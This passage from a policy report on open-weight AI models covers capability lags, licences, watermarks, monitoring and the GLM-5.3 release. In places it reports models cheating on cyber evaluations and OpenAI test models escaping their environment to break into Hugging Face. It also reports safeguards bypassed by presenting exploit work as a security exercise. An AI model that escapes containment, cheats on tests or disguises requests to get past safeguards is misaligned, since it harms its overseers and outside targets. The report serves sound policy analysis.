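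Groups outside government also measure the lag. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) combined several hacking benchmarks for Epoch AI and placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general capability index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on that index with 337 points, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

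| Source | Open-weight model | Domain | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | All domains tested | 6 months |
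| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Simulated networks | About 4.5 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General capability | 64 days at publication of the weights; 93 days on 3 December |

By CAISI's measurements, GLM-5.2 was two months closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. Epoch AI found the opposite pattern, with an average lag of four months on its general index and six to seven months in hacking. A general figure is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the capability a government is worried about.

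The measured gap also depends on which tasks are chosen within a domain. GLM-5.2 was further behind on long attacks than on short tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was further behind on private tests than on public ones. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to compare models from different years on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects when it was written. Once nearly all models solve a test, it makes them look equal. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

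Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance, which includes writing better prompts, supplying tools and allowing more attempts. CAISI found that leaving out a prompt recommended by Z.ai lowered GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5–10%. UK AISI made no special elicitation effort in July and said that it had probably slightly underestimated the open-weight models. Scores can also overstate a model's skill if testers count cheating as success. In the same month, AISI reported that it had found cheating by models in all its cyber capability evaluations.

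Two testers who agree on an open-weight model's score can still report different lags because they compare it with different closed models. Raschka counted only publicly available models and noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. UK AISI's December comparison used Mythos 5, which most people cannot access. Including restricted models can only lengthen the lag or leave it unchanged, since a restricted model may have reached the score first.

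Estimates of the lag depend on their date, because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The 29 days between 4 November and 3 December account for the whole difference between Raschka's two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Timing may also explain some of the difference between Epoch AI's and UK AISI's estimates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe GLM-5.3 as level with the best closed models of "6-7 months ago". If they were counting back from October, about two of those months had passed since Z.ai released the model in August.

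For defenders, the useful measure is the time between the day they could first use a closed model with a given capability and the day anyone could download an open model that matches it, but none of these estimates measures exactly that.

### What a benchmark gap leaves out about harm

The simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones because they had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and most had a planted route to the target. In "The Last Ones" and the basic version of Doing Life, the attacker also started with access to the network. UK AISI said its results did not necessarily show that a model could break into a well-defended network. The results are better evidence about attacks on small organisations with weak security.

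A capable model causes harm only if someone uses it successfully against a real target. Epoch AI reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair reason not to infer damage directly from test scores, but it is little evidence about open-weight models, because OpenAI hosted GPT-5.5 and could monitor its users.

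Events in late 2026 are also hard to interpret. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) discusses "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws that some people took as a sign that the risks had begun to materialise. But a disclosure can mean that defenders found the flaw before attackers did. Lambert thought the strain on security teams looked like a sign that the system was working, because more people and money were going into fixing software. To connect harm to the open-closed gap, investigators would need to know which model an attacker used and whether a closed one would have refused.

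The benchmark gap can also make open-weight models look less useful to attackers than they are. CAISI and UK AISI tested closed models with safeguards off to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with safeguards on. An attacker may therefore achieve more with a weaker open-weight model than with a stronger closed one. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, and none of these techniques worked on Claude with its safeguards on. This comparison needs independent confirmation because it comes from Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. However, CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-building tasks.

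UK AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking results. Biology is the most important omission from these measurements. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the US models did, but it did not check whether the answers were correct. A government therefore cannot use the four-to-seven-month lag in hacking to estimate how long it has to prepare for biological misuse.

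## Studies of licences, documentation and copies after release

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of its technical control over the model, but it can still post documents alongside the weights that explain how the model behaves and how people may use it. Researchers have studied how complete these documents are, whether people who modify a model pass on its licence terms, and how well anyone can trace a copy or its output to the source.

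### What 500 model cards contain

A model card is a page that describes a model, usually including its intended uses, performance and limitations. An acceptable-use policy (AUP) lists uses that the developer forbids, such as writing malware. A licence gives legal permission to copy, change and share the model, sometimes on conditions. Meta makes its AUP part of the Llama licence, so anyone who breaks the policy also breaks the licence. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that sets no limits on use.

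Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They searched the model cards for safety-related words, using NIST risk categories, and recorded each model's acceptable use policy (AUP) and licence.

| Item | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
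| Model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Acceptable-use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The most common safety topics were information security (288 models), chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (256), and harmful bias (183). These counts come from a keyword search, which shows only that a model card mentions a topic. Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections contained only general warnings, such as that a model may produce harmful content, and omitted how the developer had tested the model and which attacks had defeated its safeguards. Developers also rarely disclosed in a standard way whether they had trained a model on another model's output, so users could not tell where its refusal behaviour came from.

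The number of safety-related words in a model card depended mainly on who made the model. Meta's and Google's cards contained many, while Alibaba's Qwen cards contained few. Download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation.

However, all 500 models were popular, and less popular ones are probably worse documented. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study in which the 1,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had better documentation than the bottom 1,000. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers about 97,900 models on the site. About 73% stated a licence, but fewer than 10% had an entry for safety risks. Requiring an entry is a stricter test than a keyword search, so the gap between 75% and 10% reflects the method as well as the sample.

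### A proposal to make the documents work together

Chae and colleagues argue that model cards inform people, acceptable use policies (AUPs) set norms and licences create legal duties, and that developers should write the three to fit together. They propose a standard "safety card" in which developers would list the other models and synthetic data used to develop a model, explain how they trained its behaviour, and report how it failed in realistic misuse tests. They also want standard wording for AUPs and a version of Apache 2.0 adapted to AI. The adapted licence would cover models and their outputs instead of source code, specify whether others may train on those outputs, and have the AUP attached.

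The Apache licence is a poor match for an acceptable use policy (AUP). It grants everyone broad rights to use the work, lists all the conditions for redistributing it, and does not require users to accept anything. A developer that posts a separate usage policy is therefore trying to forbid what its own licence allows. Alibaba did this with Qwen, which made up 19.2% of the 500 models sampled. Most Qwen models carried the Apache licence, and neither their model cards nor their licences mentioned Alibaba's usage policy. Across the sample, 61.4% of models had similarly permissive licences.

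An adapted licence would remove the contradiction, but it would not be open source, because the accepted definition forbids limits on the field of use. Critics point out that developers have reason to describe their own models too favourably, and that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform consumers. Chae and colleagues reply that outside audits could check the cards, and that the cards' main readers are developers with more technical knowledge than consumers.

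Nobody has tested whether coordinated documents reduce misuse. Chae and colleagues suggest comparing misuse rates between models with more and less complete documents. The results would be hard to interpret, since developers that write careful documents may also take more care in training.

### Why a licence binds some users and not others

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT from an early Llama model with 13 billion weights. Meta's policy forbids military use, and the company said the army was not authorised to use its models. But Meta could not recall the weights and had little prospect of enforcing a court order against a Chinese military institute. An American company that broke the same terms would have assets a court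 could seize and customers who might object.

Chae and colleagues describe legal obstacles that developers face even in a sympathetic court. A contract binds people who have agreed to it, and US courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that a website links to without clear notice. A developer has a stronger case if its download page makes people click "accept", but someone who gets the file from a colleague may never see that page.

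A copyright owner can forbid copying even by people who never accepted a licence, but copyright may not cover a model's weights. It protects works by human authors, and training software produces the weights. Courts have not settled the question, but Chae and colleagues think weights are less likely than source code to qualify. If weights do not qualify, a person who never accepted the licence may not need permission to copy them.

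The developer also has to learn of the violation. ChatBIT became known because its makers described it in a research paper, which someone planning a fraud would not do.

Use restrictions have the most effect on organisations that read contracts carefully, can be sued and want to keep their business partners. Other users may face no restrictions. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that a government can run gpt-oss on isolated classified networks without negotiating a usage policy with OpenAI.

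### How use restrictions disappear from derivatives

A fine-tuned model inherits most of the original model's abilities, but the original's terms of use appear with it only if whoever fine-tuned it restates them. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often people restate these terms. They collected data on 2,142,823 public Hugging Face models in October 2025 and identified 1,033,781 links between a model and one derived from it.

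They then selected 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses such as surveillance or malware, and followed 133,812 descendants for up to ten steps. One step is a single modification, such as fine-tuning a model or merging it with another. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps:

share still showing a restriction ≈ 0.5^(steps ÷ 1.31)

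Starting from 100%, a decline at this rate leaves about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could tell from public pages which terms applied to a descendant. They could not determine this if, for example, the descendant's or an ancestor's licence was missing. After one step, only 38% of descendants had enough clear evidence. The share was sometimes above 50% between steps two and four, then fell to 26% at step six and 9% at step seven. Xu and colleagues call step seven the "governance horizon" because the share drops below their 20% threshold. This term overstates the quality of the records, since most direct derivatives already lacked the necessary evidence.

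The study covers one platform on one date and measures which restrictions people can see on a model's page. A restriction that does not appear there may still be legally binding.

Visible licence labels can also be wrong. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced supply chains that link datasets, models and software. In 91,067 of 232,270 chains (39%), an unknown licence at an earlier stage became a definite one later. A company that checks only the final label could miss conditions set earlier in the chain.

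For comparison, Xu and colleagues followed Python software packages that depended on others with strict GPL licences, which require derived software to keep the same terms. On a scale from 0 to 1, average strictness fell from 1 to 0.42 in two steps, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. The researchers' explanation is that a software package names the packages it relies on, so anyone can look up their licences, whereas a modified model is a new file with no built-in link to the old one. The comparison is only suggestive, because the software figure is an average strictness score and the model figure is the share of models showing a restriction.

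The researchers also simulated rules that Hugging Face could adopt. In one, the platform copied licence information from parent models to derivatives that lacked it. This did not change the horizon if the platform filled in fewer than half of the missing licences, because many families of models had no ancestor with a known licence to copy. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence worked better. With 75% enforcement, the average horizon increased from 7 steps to about 20.

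However, that simulation assigned a restrictive licence wherever no earlier information existed, which made a model's status definite without showing that it was correct. Real uploaders might also pick a licence at random to complete the form, which would add to the false labels that *Don't Trust the Label* describes.

### Who can still act

Hosting platforms are one of several parties with some control over a model after release. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang mapped the others in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, written for the non-profit Partnership on AI after a workshop in April 2024. In the paper, "value chain" means everyone involved in taking a model from raw materials to users. The table covers the parties that can act once the weights are public.

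| Party | Example | What it can still do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Meta | Publish guidance and safety tools, collect reports of misuse, enforce the licence | Cannot see or withdraw private copies |
| Modifier | LMSYS, which made Vicuna from Llama | Keep or strengthen safeguards and test the new version | May have removed the safeguards on purpose |
| Hosting platform | Hugging Face | Review, hide or remove models and suspend uploaders | Cannot reach copies already downloaded |
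| Cloud provider | Google Cloud | Close the accounts of customers who break its terms | Often cannot tell what customers run |
| Application builder | Meta, for its chatbot's website | Filter outputs, monitor use and ban users | Controls only its own application |
| Distribution platform | Facebook | Limit the spread of harmful content | Acts after someone has made the content |

Developers, modifiers and platforms can each reduce the harm from sexual images made without consent, even if one of the others does nothing. A developer can screen such images out of its training data, a modifier can add filters, and platforms can remove the images and the models specialised for making them.

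Hosting platforms have more power over people who upload models than over people who download them. Partnership on AI attributes this to platforms' reliance on user accounts to enforce their rules. A platform could also review documents before accepting a model, but this would slow developers who update their work often and might make the platform resemble a publisher responsible for the content.

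As adapting models becomes a business of its own, the people and companies that do it deserve more attention. Some of them also acquire legal duties. Developers who attach strict licences to their safest models may lose users to less restricted ones.

The report lists 15 measures but assigns none of them to cloud companies, even though its map includes those companies. It records what workshop participants thought each party should do, and it gives no data on how well the measures work. GitHub, which co-hosted the workshop, is a hosting platform, so it has an interest in what the report says such platforms should do.

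### How to trace a derivative to its source

A platform can enforce rules about derivatives only if it knows which model each one came from. Xu and colleagues reconstructed these family links from public pages in several steps:

1. They read the field in which uploaders can name the base model.
2. They searched the card for phrases such as "fine-tuned from" and the model's name for endings that indicate a compressed copy.
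3. They matched the names they found to the full list of models on the site.
4. They removed false leads, such as models that a card mentioned only in a table of test results.

The researchers checked their method against GPT-5's judgement on a sample of 417 models. About 94% of the links the method found were correct, and it found about 94% of the links that existed. It was weaker on models with no parent, correctly recognising only about 69% of them. It also depends on what uploaders write, so an uploader can defeat it by renaming a model and leaving the base-model field blank.

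An investigator who has the suspect file can compare the weights instead. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, can confirm an exact copy, but changing a single weight produces a different code. To find modified copies, the investigator can measure how close the two sets of weights are. Light fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly, so w′ usually stays much closer to w than an unrelated model's weights are. Heavy retraining and merging weaken this evidence, and it is absent if someone trained a model with a different architecture using only the first model's answers.

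Developers can also plant a watermark, or fingerprint, in a model's weights before release, for example by training the model to give an odd, secret reply to a secret prompt. If a suspect model gives the same reply, it probably descends from the original. Partnership on AI warns that determined people may remove such marks. The developer also needs access to the suspect model to test it, and will not have that access if the model's owner runs it privately.

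### How watermarks in text work and fail

An output watermark marks the text a model writes rather than the model's weights. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) explains why the usual methods fail for open-weight models. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and separate software then chooses one. In a common method, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to select a "green list" of tokens, perhaps a quarter of the vocabulary, and makes those tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens.

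Suppose a text has 200 tokens. Without a watermark, about 50 should be green (200 × 0.25), with a standard deviation of about 6:

√(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 6.1

A count of 80 green tokens is almost five standard deviations above the expected number, which would happen by chance in only about two in a million texts.

A provider that hosts its model can watermark every answer by favouring certain tokens as the text is generated. People who run the model themselves can choose tokens with ordinary software and leave the watermark out. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to build the preference for those tokens into the weights.

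*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) describes a way to watermark a model's text by changing only the model's last layer, which turns its internal calculations into scores for each token. The detector compares how likely a text is under the watermarked model and under the original. It recognised over 99% of watermarked texts while wrongly flagging 1% of others. After another model paraphrased the texts, it recognised 91% of those from Llama-2-7B and 79% of those from Mistral-7B.

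The method works only if the developer keeps the original weights private, because anyone with both the original and watermarked weights could find the watermark by subtracting one from the other. Developers therefore cannot use it on models whose original weights are already public. Outsiders also have to rely on the developer to run the detector.

Changes to the model can also damage a watermark, even when nobody intends to remove it. People routinely fine-tune open models, merge them, remove some of their weights or store the weights at lower precision. Gloaguen and colleagues tested the watermarking methods available in early 2025, and none survived all these changes. *MarkTune* (2025) and *OpenMarkX* (2025) report tests of newer methods. The rates below all allow 1% false alarms, but they come from tests on different models and texts, so they do not show which watermark is best.

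| Source | Change to the watermarked model | Texts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Bakshi and colleagues | Instruction fine-tuning, tested on news-like text | 100% |
| Bakshi and colleagues | The same, tested on answers to instructions | 70% |
| *MarkTune* | None | 96% |
| *MarkTune* | Weights stored at lower precision | 75% |
| *MarkTune* | Merging | 58% |
| *OpenMarkX* | Merging with the original model | 28% |
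| *OpenMarkX* | Mathematics fine-tuning, 300 steps | 43% |
| *OpenMarkX* | Mathematics fine-tuning, 1,500 steps | 17% |

Merging a watermarked model with its unwatermarked original is a harsh test of the watermark, because most users would not have the original. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) describes a method that helps the watermark survive merging better without making it stronger beforehand. Fine-tuning remains a serious weakness, since it is an ordinary use of open models and can also erase the watermark.

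When few texts carry a watermark, most of the texts a detector flags can be false alarms, even if its detection rate is good. Suppose a website checks a million texts, of which 10,000 came from the watermarked model. A detector that recognises 70% of them flags 7,000 correctly. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also wrongly flags 9,900 of the other 990,000. A correct result identifies the model but not the person who used it.

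### Monitoring models in use

The remaining way to learn what happens after release is to watch models in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, surveyed this work for CAISI in a report numbered NIST AI 800-4. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with government and outside experts. They sorted monitoring into six categories:

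- whether a system still works as intended;
- whether its service is reliable;
- how people interact with it;
- whether it is secure against attack and misuse;
- whether it complies with laws and rules;
- what large-scale effects it has on people.

Under the last category, the report lists the downstream effects of open-weight models as a separate barrier. One participant called these models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract." Participants also said that many organisations do not check for violations of their terms, including the use of fine-tuned models to generate sexual images of children.

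Reports of harm are another source of evidence, but participants said that incident tracking depends heavily on news coverage. Incident databases use different criteria, no central body collects reports, and companies have little incentive to submit them. Closer monitoring could fill some gaps but could also reduce privacy, because usage logs may contain personal information.

The NIST (2026) report lists problems but does not estimate how common each one is or set requirements. NIST published it in March and invited comments on how the agency could best support monitoring.

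Public records miss almost all private use. A download count does not show how many people later copied the file or what they did with it. Xu and colleagues could not include models that people modified but never uploaded. They left out repositories with restricted access and did not cover direct file sharing or other sites, such as ModelScope. People with something to hide have good reason to use these channels, so the models on Hugging Face are not a representative sample of those in use.

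Misuse can also go unrecorded when its effects are visible. A victim of fraud may not realise that a model wrote the message, and an investigator who suspects AI may not be able to tell which model it was. For a database of harm from open-weight models, one can write:

recorded cases = actual cases × share noticed × share traced to an open-weight model × share reported

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 cases of misuse occur. If people notice 20% of them, trace 10% of those to a model and report half of the traced cases, the database contains 10 cases. If investigators become twice as good at tracing, it contains 20, even though the amount of misuse has not changed.

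## How developers decided on particular releases

Two releases in the summer of 2026 show how developers weighed these risks. In July the American start-up Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling, arguing that the model added little to what people could already download. In August Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Around the time of Inkling's release, Hugging Face used an older GLM model to investigate a break-in, a documented case of open weights helping a defender. Most of these details come from the companies.

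### Inkling and the models already available

Mira Murati, who leads Thinking Machines, was at OpenAI in 2019 when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, her company put the full weights of its Inkling model on Hugging Face on launch day, 15 July. It withheld the weights of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until it had tested them.

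Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published after both releases, explains that the company asked whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company considered it necessary that its model's dangerous capabilities not exceed those of existing models, but not sufficient, because a model that is no more capable can still be easier to misuse. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

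The company's own tests covered weapons and hacking, general misuse, and harmful prompts in 17 languages paired with harmless look-alikes. Four outside organisations also had early access:

- Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable users, for example in conversations about suicide or eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
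- Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might scheme, sabotage its work or recognise tests.

The company says the testers found no capability that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow. In some areas the testers compared safeguards instead, and did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker than those of other open-weight models. This comparison sets a low standard, since GLM-5.2, for example, rarely refuses hacking tasks.

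Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, and found them comparable to existing open-weight models on weapons and hacking tasks. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it also trained the model to be better at biology and hacking, so the Inkling test is weaker evidence about the capabilities a skilled attacker could add. Thinking Machines' account gives its conclusions without scores, so readers cannot tell how close the comparisons were.

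Thinking Machines proposes releasing more capable models in stages. Defenders would get early hosted access to find and fix weaknesses, and vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model to build tools that detect attacks. Vetted researchers would study its internal workings, and monitored public use would reveal patterns of misuse before the company published any weights. The company sells hosted fine-tuning through its Tinker platform, so it has a commercial interest in the fine-tuning stage. It has not decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or what should halt the process, but it has promised a more detailed framework.

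### Why Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and differs only in its post-training. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company wrote that hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the unplanned part was the jump in the model's ability to build exploits. In Z.ai's own tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

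Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter post by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes Z.ai's plan to have selected security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings before it offered broader access and an API. Z.ai would publish the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations and preparations. Lambert also notes that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use the model from launch day. This early access is consistent with the plan if the restriction applied mainly to the riskiest functions. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) supports that reading, reporting that Z.ai reserved sensitive exploit features for vetted partners.

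Z.ai could screen requests with a classifier and monitor the model's written reasoning while it hosted the model. Axios reports that the company acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety in public as a reason for delaying open weights. Concordia later wrote a risk-management framework with Z.ai, so he was not fully independent.

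### What happened in the two weeks

The best-documented checks took place before the announcement. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) names two universities, Tsinghua and Nankai, and six security companies or laboratories, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, that worked with Z.ai on testing. They reported 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. This work showed that GLM models can help defenders find flaws but did not measure how well the model's safeguards would prevent misuse. Z.ai also has close ties to Tsinghua, where its first models originated.

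Much less is public about the two weeks of safety evaluation. In 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report, Z.ai executive Li Zixuan says the company added this "comprehensive" evaluation because of the model's hacking ability. The model card details the capability benchmarks, including the time limits and permitted websites, but gives no results from the safety evaluation. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the card which misuse Z.ai tested for, whether anyone fine-tuned the model to remove its refusals, or what result would have postponed the release further.

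Z.ai released the weights on time, although sources disagree about the day. 凤凰网 reports that Z.ai announced them on the evening of 28 August, two weeks after the launch. *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian technology company noze, dates the release to 25 August. Z.ai may have uploaded the files before announcing them, which would explain the difference. The delay after the launch was therefore 11 to 14 days.

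The delay did not apply to a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had released Flash's weights while the main model's were still due. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the main model 94,403 times, according to noze. The article gives no hacking scores for Flash, so it is unclear how much its early release reduced the delay's effect.

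Z.ai also put one unusual condition in the main model's licence. A company with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review by Z.ai before it sells access to the model as a service. The condition affects the largest cloud companies, which already have security teams and much to lose in a lawsuit. Smaller hosting companies and anyone running a private copy need no review.

Several outside assessments appeared only after the weights were public. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI published its findings on 17 September, 20 days after the announced release, and their own study for Anthropic followed 12 days later. On 29 October, AsiaOne reported tests by Irregular in which the model also repeatedly ignored instructions. If any of these assessments had found a reason to keep the weights private, it would have come too late to prevent their release.

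The next day Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave further details of Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox. They presented the work to GLM-5.3 as a security exercise, and no provider they used blocked it. That included Z.ai's own hosted service in October, whatever Z.ai had strengthened in August. Stricter filters might have blocked the attack, but they might also have blocked genuine security work.

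### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after a break-in

Hugging Face had run into such filters in July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI agent system planted a malicious dataset, ran code on the company's servers, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The attacker left a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff wanted to use language models to reconstruct what had happened, which meant giving the models many real attack commands.

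The company's staff first tried leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

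The attacker turned out to be a pair of OpenAI models. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote an outside post-mortem, writes in a summary for the security training organisation SANS that OpenAI had been testing them on a hacking benchmark with their refusals reduced. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for the benchmark's answers. Neither was open-weight, so keeping their weights private had not prevented the attack.

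Hugging Face's account confirms that hosted models blocked its work and an open-weight model did not. The company hosts open-weight models and has an interest in their reputation, but it said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised others to prepare for incidents by choosing and checking a model that runs on their own equipment. The post-mortem, which Hugging Face's team reviewed, makes the same recommendation.

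A hosted service could meet part of this need. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, advises organisations to apply in advance for a trusted-access programme whose model can assist with incident response. Access would avoid many refusals, but the organisation would still have to send sensitive logs to OpenAI.

The benefits of a release, like its risks, depend on what it adds to the models already available. Another open-weight model might have handled the logs equally well, and Hugging Face does not report trying one. The case is good evidence for making a model as capable as GLM-5.2 available to download. It is weaker evidence for publishing GLM-5.3, because Hugging Face needed help understanding an attack rather than building one.

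### Comparing the two releases

| | Inkling | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | No material risk beyond existing open-weight models | None published; weights to follow once evaluations were complete |
| Evidence published by the developer | Conclusions from three kinds of test, without scores | Detailed capability scores; no safety results in the model card |
| Test with refusals trained away | Yes | None reported |
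| Outside review before the weights were public | Four named organisations, each with its own area | Universities and security firms searched for software flaws; selected partners evaluated the model |
| Delay after announcement | None for Inkling; Inkling-Small waited for testing | 11 to 14 days |

GLM-5.3 would have struggled to pass the test that Thinking Machines applied to Inkling. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench by Z.ai's own figures, while Kimi K3, whose weights were already public, scored 32.2%. Z.ai delayed the release but did not claim that the model added nothing. Once GLM-5.3 was downloadable, it became part of the baseline, so Thinking Machines' test is much stricter for the leading developer than for the others.

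The fixed date is another weakness in Z.ai's process, because a safety evaluation can change a release only if the developer is willing to miss its deadline. Outsiders cannot know whether Z.ai was willing to. Thinking Machines set no public deadline for Inkling, but it disclosed its reasoning only after the release, too late for anyone to use it to object.

These accounts cannot prove that either decision was right. Companies choose what to report, and they have more reason to describe a release they judged safe than a failed test or an abandoned model. Later events cannot prove this either. If nobody reports harm from Inkling, attackers may have preferred a stronger model. Misuse of GLM-5.3 would not show whether the two-week delay prevented other attacks.

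### Was two weeks long enough?

On 17 August, three days after Z.ai's announcement, Brockman warned that an open-weight model due at the end of the month seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* identifies the model as GLM-5.3. OpenAI competes with Z.ai and sells security tools, but Brockman described a real practical problem. Old flaws are common, and organisations have to find and fix them before attackers do.

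Two weeks is very little time for that work. Z.ai's list of vulnerabilities averages about nine per project (2,436 ÷ 269). Publishing fixes also gives attackers clues, as in the Firefox experiment. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to build an attack, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. A delay that prompts a rush of fixes therefore helps only if users receive the fixes before the developer releases the weights. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates weekly, so two weeks might be enough for a browser, but many organisations update their other software much more slowly.

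Z.ai did give some defenders a head start. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a Wired article, describes OpenVuln, a service that Z.ai launched with GLM-5.3 to scan code for vulnerabilities. It also says that the head of Vercel, a web-hosting company whose engineers had tested the model, expects its low cost to help defensive work. Some defenders had also been using comparable or stronger closed models since April. For them, the delay added two weeks to the roughly four months they had to prepare.

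Lambert doubts that one company's precautions matter much when open weights are coming anyway: "If not GLM-5.3, then another model." He thinks the least careful developer determines how fast capabilities spread. He says Chinese developers probably release models within days of finishing them, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. He also says benchmark rankings directly affect Z.ai's share price. A long delay would therefore cost Z.ai a great deal and might not protect anyone.

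As with restrictions in general, this objection is weaker against a short delay:

time gained = the shorter of (length of the delay, time until an equal open model appears)

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 68 days after Z.ai announced those of GLM-5.3. If Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first other open model to match GLM-5.3, Z.ai's two-week delay postponed public access to a model that capable by the full two weeks. Waiting another six months would have postponed it by only 68 more days, unless Moonshot had waited too.

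## What laws and government policies require of open-weight models

Thinking Machines and Z.ai each decided for themselves how much evidence they needed before publishing a model. A government can take over part of that decision by requiring tests or reports before release. It can also fine a developer afterwards, but it cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. What it can still enforce after publication depends on whether it can reach the developer, a company that modifies or hosts the model, or someone selling a product built on it.

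### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for AI models and for AI systems, the finished products that use them. The model rules apply to "general-purpose AI models", a category that covers most foundation models. As a rough test, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 operations (single calculations) to train it and it can generate language, images or video. A developer that offers such a model in the EU under its own name is the model's "provider", even if the developer is based elsewhere. Uploading the weights for download counts as offering the model.

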